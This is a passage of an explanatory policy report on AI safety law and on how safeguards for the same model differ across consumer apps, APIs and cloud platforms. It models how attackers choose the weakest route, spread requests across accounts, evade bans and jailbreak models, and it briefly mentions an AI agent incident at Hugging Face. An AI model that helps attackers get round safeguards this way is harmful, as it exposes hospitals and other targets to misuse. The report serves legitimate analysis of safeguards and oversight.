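| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | The company offering the chatbot | Since January 1, 2026 |
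| California's SB 53 on frontier AI | Developers of the largest models | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI | Developers of the largest models | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The model's provider, usually its developer | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

None of these laws appears to give AWS duties merely because it hosts another company's model, though Amazon may have duties for the models it develops itself. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order doesn't by itself suspend any state law.

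SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots in California to provide many of the crisis features that don't come with the model. They must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, publish that procedure on their website, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

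New York also requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. Companies must remind every user, not just minors, that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

These duties fall on the company that makes the chatbot available to users. That company is OpenAI if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, and the toymaker or app developer if the product is theirs. SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A talking teddy bear that remembers a child probably qualifies. The makers of the career app would argue that theirs is a productivity tool. If it is, California wouldn't require them to show a helpline.

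SB 53 applies to developers, and its strictest rules are for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require them to break down their safeguards by app, API or cloud platform. It also wouldn't cover the career app's answer, because harm to one person is far below its threshold for catastrophic risk.

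However, SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This could matter for claims about which routes a safeguard covers. For example, a California court might have to decide whether a reasonable reader would think OpenAI's claim to monitor all of Astra's tool use includes the copy on Bedrock. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

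After amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul, New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The RAISE Act doesn't apply until January.

### What Europe asks developers to report

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators and for "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products. Model providers can show they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission has accepted as adequate for that purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers include demanding information, gaining access to a model and recalling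 it.

The code includes a standard *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who should receive each item. Developers must offer downstream providers their items without being asked, but regulators get theirs only on request. The form covers methods of distribution and licences, according to the law firm Freshfields. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the developer has 14 days to supply it.

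The career app's makers could therefore ask OpenAI about Astra's capabilities and limits. They may learn less about Bedrock's safeguards, because the form describes the model, which AWS didn't develop.

The strongest models also come under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code. The chapter applies to models and "not AI systems", but signatories recognise that their risk assessments should include other software the model may be integrated into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. OpenAI could easily foresee Microsoft's filters around Astra because it knew before launch that Azure would offer the model.

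The code comes close to requiring a list of safeguards for each distribution channel, but doesn't do so explicitly. Signatories have to consider how they release and distribute the model when choosing safeguards. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, they describe the versions on the market and any differences in risk mitigation between them. Fable and Mythos would clearly need separate descriptions. It is less clear whether Astra on Azure is a different "version" from Astra on OpenAI's API, since the weights are the same and only the surrounding checks differ.

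The purpose of the code favours including differences in safeguards between access routes. A regulator can't judge the risk that Astra will help with hacking if it knows about OpenAI's classifiers but not about an access route that lacks them. But this information might not reach customers, because developers send the full reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

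### When a true claim misleads

A company can deceive customers without stating anything false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has used the same basic test since 1983. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. States have their own versions of this rule, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that attorneys general already use them against AI companies.

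The FTC's case against Workado shows how a company can mislead customers by applying a test result too widely. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had developed the underlying model for academic writing, and it was right only 53% of the time on general text. Workado settled in 2025 and agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

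The same reasoning can apply to the school that reads OpenAI's launch claim about under-18s as a promise about its own pupils. A reasonable school might not realise that OpenAI tested Astra with its under-18 protections on, and pupils' safety would matter to its decision. Mentioning that condition in the system card may not be enough. The FTC has long held that accurate details further down don't necessarily correct a misleading headline, because many readers see only the headline.

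OpenAI would have a stronger defence against a bank. Regulators consider how a statement would strike its intended audience, and a bank with its own engineers can be expected to read the card before it builds anything. State consumer laws may not protect large businesses at all. The Kansas law, for example, protects individuals, sole proprietors and family partnerships, so a one-person app developer could complain under it, but a bank could not.

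It also matters who made the statement. If a toymaker prints "powered by ChatGPT" on a box, parents may assume the toy has the protections they have read about in the ChatGPT app. They could be wrong even if the toy does use an OpenAI model and OpenAI's statements about its app are accurate. The toymaker would be the obvious target for a deception claim because it put the name on the box.

### The October suits against OpenAI

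On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that long passages in the complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Florida had brought a similar case in June, and Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

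The product at issue is mainly ChatGPT. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions on ChatGPT, particularly for minors. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a website and a mobile app, and challenges advertisements that presented it to parents as safe for teenagers. Bernard and Hendrix mention that the states also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for the app, which have no equivalent on the API.

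OpenAI's reply is about ChatGPT too. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and "age-appropriate model protections". Only the last is built into the model. Even if a court accepted the whole reply, it would learn very little about how safe Astra is in a homework app.

Some of the disputed statements, however, are about OpenAI as a whole, not just the app. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which an API customer could also have relied on. The eight states cite OpenAI's nonprofit status and an unfulfilled pledge to use more of its computing power for safety research. But the alleged victims in the reports on these cases were using ChatGPT, so the states would need different evidence to show that OpenAI had misled API customers.

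The complaints also cover AI agents, including the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states criticised the company for running the agent involved "without production classifiers". No customer was using the agent. Running it this way is hard to treat as a deceptive claim about ChatGPT, and Iowa has made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count in its suit.

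The suits are therefore unlikely to decide whether OpenAI misled the people who buy its models through the API or Bedrock. A victory for the states could still affect those customers, depending on what the courts order. Florida wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC. An order in those words would not cover OpenAI's statements to API customers, and an order to add warnings to ChatGPT would not require them in the career app.

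Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that the state wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Arkansas also wants a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. Granting either request could delay new OpenAI models on consumer apps, developer APIs and cloud platforms alike. Courts may be reluctant to order such restrictions in a consumer deception case. The state is also seeking $10,000 per violation, which is a more ordinary remedy.

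Timing may also complicate the cases. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. A court would have to consider which version of ChatGPT each statement described and which version the injured person used.

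A state can bring a separate case about an operator's product. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) announced a letter from 44 attorneys general to model developers such as Anthropic and Google and companion-app companies such as Chai AI and Nomi AI. The law firm Kelley Drye reports in *State AGs and Consumer Protection* that the Kansas attorney general's office believes it has broad authority over misleading products.

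### Official advice on testing safeguards

Governments have published advice on testing safeguards, but it is voluntary and gives little detail about access routes. In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute set out a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. A developer should state what its safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are good enough, plan how to reassess them after launch, and justify its conclusion.

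The first step makes it harder to ignore apps, APIs and cloud platforms, though none of the steps is specifically about them. Suppose OpenAI requires that no amateur be able to use Astra to break into a hospital. An amateur could try this through ChatGPT or a product on Azure, so evidence from ChatGPT alone wouldn't be enough. If OpenAI limited the requirement to its own services, it would need less evidence, but readers could see that the claim didn't cover Azure.

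The US standards agency, NIST, comes closer to a rule about routes in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which advises organisations to demonstrate an AI system's performance in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions they developed it for. For the career app, that means testing Astra on Bedrock with the app's own system prompt and filters. Only the app's makers can easily do this, because neither OpenAI nor AWS has the finished product. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, also includes advice for other companies in the supply chain, such as those that host models.

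Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a few practices, including deliberately designing an AI system to encourage self-harm. A company that finds a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's framework, which is otherwise voluntary. A developer isn't liable under the law merely because somebody else used its system in a prohibited way.

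## Whether the weakest route decides how safe a model is

If ChatGPT blocks an extortionist's request for help breaking into a hospital's computers, the extortionist can try a coding assistant built on the API, then a product on a cloud platform, and stay with whichever blocks the fewest requests. A figure measured on the best-protected route would then overstate how well the model resists misuse.

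A route's block rate is the share of harmful requests that its safeguards stop. A company that wants a single figure for a model can average these rates, weighting each route by its share of traffic:

average block rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + (share₃ × rate₃)

An attacker who can choose any route faces only the lowest rate:

attacker's block rate = the smallest of rate₁, rate₂ and rate₃

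The numbers in this example are invented:

| Route | Share of traffic | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 70% | 99% |
| API | 25% | 97% |
| Cloud platform | 5% | 80% |

On average, the safeguards block 97.55% of harmful requests, so 2.45% get through. An attacker who picks the cloud platform succeeds 20% of the time, which is about eight times the average rate and 20 times the app's rate.

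The two measures also lead to different priorities. A company that judged itself by the average would improve the app first, because raising the app's block rate from 99% to 99.9% would lift the average to 98.18%, while raising the cloud platform's rate from 80% to 90% would lift it only to 98.05%. But the change to the cloud platform would halve the success rate of an attacker there, which the change to the app would not affect.

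Some attackers won't compare routes. If one in ten did, and the rest used the routes in the same proportions as everyone else, 4.2% of harmful requests would get through. If half did, 11.2% would.

No company covered here publishes block rates by route, so outsiders can't repeat this calculation with real numbers. The cloud platform isn't always the weakest route. In August, for example, Bedrock still had Fable's stricter biology classifier after the Claude app had moved to a looser one.

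An attacker can also use several routes at once. If the three routes in the example made their mistakes independently, all three would block a given request only 76.8% of the time (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.80). An attacker who tried every request on every route would get 23.2% through, more than on the cloud platform alone. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI expects attackers to combine permitted steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools".

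### What it costs to use a route

The route with the lowest block rate may not be the weakest, because access to it may be restricted. In OpenAI's tests of Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of exploit-writing tasks, but an extortionist would first have to pass OpenAI's vetting or take over an approved account. Judging Astra by its lowest block rate alone would ignore that barrier and rate the model as almost unprotected against hacking.

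It makes more sense to compare what each harmful answer costs the attacker:

cost per answer = cost of opening an account ÷ (requests before a ban × share that get through)

Suppose the provider bans an account after 20 requests on either route. On the cloud platform, four of the 20 get through, so if opening a business account there takes 40 hours of faking paperwork, each answer takes ten hours of work. The app blocks 99% of requests, so an attacker needs five accounts, on average, to get one answer. If each account takes half an hour to open, that answer takes two and a half hours, which makes the app the easier route even though it blocks a larger share of requests.

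The result depends heavily on whether anyone notices the attacker. If the cloud company banned the account only after 2,000 requests, the attacker would get 400 answers, spending six minutes on each.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also measures safeguards by the attacker's effort. In the proposal, a team of testers tries to get a set of harmful requests answered while the developer records how long it takes. A second team measures how long it takes to get around identity checks and return after a ban, and the developer adds that time. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would keep trying for that long.

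In their formula, an attacker who needs r answers and can make Q requests a day would finish in r/Q days on an unprotected model. Getting around the safeguards adds E(r) days, so the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success.

Suppose an attacker needs 30 answers and can get three a day without safeguards, so the work takes ten days. If safeguards add 50 days in the app but only five on a cloud platform, the attacker needs 60 days through the app and 15 through the cloud platform. If most amateurs give up within a month, the app's safeguards would stop most of them, while the cloud platform's would stop far fewer.

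Clymer and colleagues build these estimates into a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a set level. The argument relies on the claim that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones in use. To make this argument for its models on Azure, OpenAI would therefore need evidence about Microsoft's safeguards.

There is evidence that attackers spread their work across routes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic describes resellers that distribute such traffic across its API and cloud platforms and replace each account it bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

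Anthropic presents this spread mainly as a way to survive bans, so it doesn't prove that the attackers were looking for weaker filters. But ease of entry evidently mattered, because fraudsters most often set up accounts through programmes for education, security research and startups. Anthropic has since tightened its checks in those programmes. It also shares technical warning signs with cloud companies and other AI developers, which makes it harder for banned users to start again elsewhere.

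### Harms that take many answers

Some attacks need one good answer, and others need dozens. Suppose that each blocked request in the earlier example carries a 5% chance of a ban. On the cloud platform, 20% of requests succeed and 4% lead to a ban (0.80 × 0.05), so the attacker has an 83% chance of getting an answer before being banned (0.20 ÷ 0.24). In the app, the chance is 17%.

If an attacker needs ten answers, the chance of getting them all falls to 16% on the cloud platform (0.83¹⁰) and to less than one in 50 million in the app. Needing more answers lowers the risk on both routes but makes the ratio between the two risks far larger.

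These figures hold only if a ban ends the attack. An attacker who can open another account continues where they stopped, as the resellers' customers did. Protection against long attacks therefore depends a lot on how hard it is to return after a ban.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning for biological weapons. It is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence, because its hypothesis is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help at several stages. The need for repeated help may not protect the hospital, since one working exploit could be enough to break into its systems. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm.

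### Attackers who use a different model

The extortionist may be able to use an open-weight model instead of Astra. Anyone can download and run such a model's weights, so no provider can ban the user. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove the model's guardrails. They may not always need to, because CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, allow help with developing exploits.

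Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this summer that they trailed in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. The difference in capability at any one time can still be large. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the Chinese model scored 32.2% in a UK-US test, while top US models averaged 76.2%.

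Suppose an attacker could carry out 75 of 100 kinds of attack using a closed model without safeguards, and 30 of those 75 using an open-weight model. If the closed model's weakest route lets through 20% of the 75, it enables 15 kinds of attack. But only nine of them are likely to be new to the attacker (20% of the 45 that the open-weight model can't help with). Those nine are likely to be among the most dangerous, because the attacker couldn't carry them out with any model they can download.

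Strengthening the weak route would therefore mostly give defenders months to patch their systems before open-weight models catch up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement over how much that helps. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July incident with OpenAI's agent. Papadatos, a critic, thinks Delangue's argument is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

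Attackers can also switch to a cheaper model from the same developer. Without surrounding safeguards, GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3% of the most severe biology jailbreaks and GPT-6 Luna refused 73.0%, compared with 98.2% for Astra. The cheaper models can't help as much, but they may be the better choice for an attacker with an easy task.

### People who don't look for weak safeguards

The reasoning about attackers doesn't apply to most harm to ordinary users. The person who lost their job uses the career app for career advice, and a child talks to an AI teddy bear because somebody bought it, and neither has compared the product's safeguards with ChatGPT's.

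The amount of harm then depends on how many people use each route, how vulnerable they are and how often the product fails them:

people who get a bad reply = users × share in a risky conversation × share of bad replies

In this example, the 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent among ChatGPT's weekly users. The other numbers are invented.

| Product | Weekly users | In a risky conversation | Bad replies | People who get one |
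|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | 10,000,000 | 0.15% | 5% | 750 |
| Career app | 2,000 | 0.15% | 30% | About 1 |
| Talking toy | 50,000 | 2% | 30% | 300 |

The consumer app has the best safeguards but still accounts for most of the harm. Halving its rate of bad replies would spare 375 people, more than eliminating bad replies from both other products. That improvement wouldn't stop an attacker, who would use one of the other products instead.

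The harm a route does depends on how vulnerable its users are as well as how many it has. The toy accounts for about 0.5% of the users in the table but over a quarter of the people who get a bad reply, because small children are more likely to end up in a risky conversation with it. An average weighted by traffic would barely reflect the toy's results.

A regulator can use a total to decide where to act first, but parents can't use it to decide whether to buy the toy, because their child faces the toy's 30% failure rate however well the chat app performs.

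Some ordinary users do look for weaker safeguards, such as a teenager who opens a second ChatGPT account to escape parental controls. The weakest-route argument partly applies to these users, although they usually have less time and skill than the extortionist and may give up after one or two attempts.

### Whether every route should meet the same minimum

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rulebook for severe risks, contains much of the case for letting safeguards differ. Google tailors its protections to the risk and the use, and notes that small or private deployments may be much less risky than large or public ones. A tool limited to 20 known hospital employees has far fewer possible attackers than a public chatbot. If it had to meet a standard designed for anonymous strangers, the hospital would face false alarms from safeguards that prevented little misuse. Vetted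 security testers, content moderators and customers with strict privacy duties would have similar complaints.

Google also considers whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection, since its own release would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for one company's decision, but if every company followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

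Google writes that some protections would work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", which is the best argument for a common minimum. Google is discussing different companies, but the point applies equally to different routes to the same model. Strong checks in the Gemini app achieve little against an attacker who can get the same help through Google Cloud.

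Anthropic comes closer to a common minimum in practice. Its rules for Covered Models apply on every platform, and its classifiers stay on even for customers exempt from data retention. A published commitment like this is easier to defend than one that covers only the developer's own products, though outsiders can't check whether the protection is equally strong everywhere.

The case for a minimum standard seems stronger for severe misuse, especially when one answer could do great harm and no open-weight model could supply it. The standard should set the least effort an attacker should need on any route and let each company choose how to achieve that. The hospital could then meet the standard partly by knowing its 20 users, while a public chatbot would need stronger classifiers and bans. A cloud company that neither checks its customers nor runs comparable classifiers would not meet the standard.

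Safeguards against everyday harms should be judged by a different standard, based on who uses the product. A toy for three-year-olds needs strict limits on sexual content whether or not anyone tries to misuse it, and a coding tool for professionals doesn't need break reminders just because the toy does.
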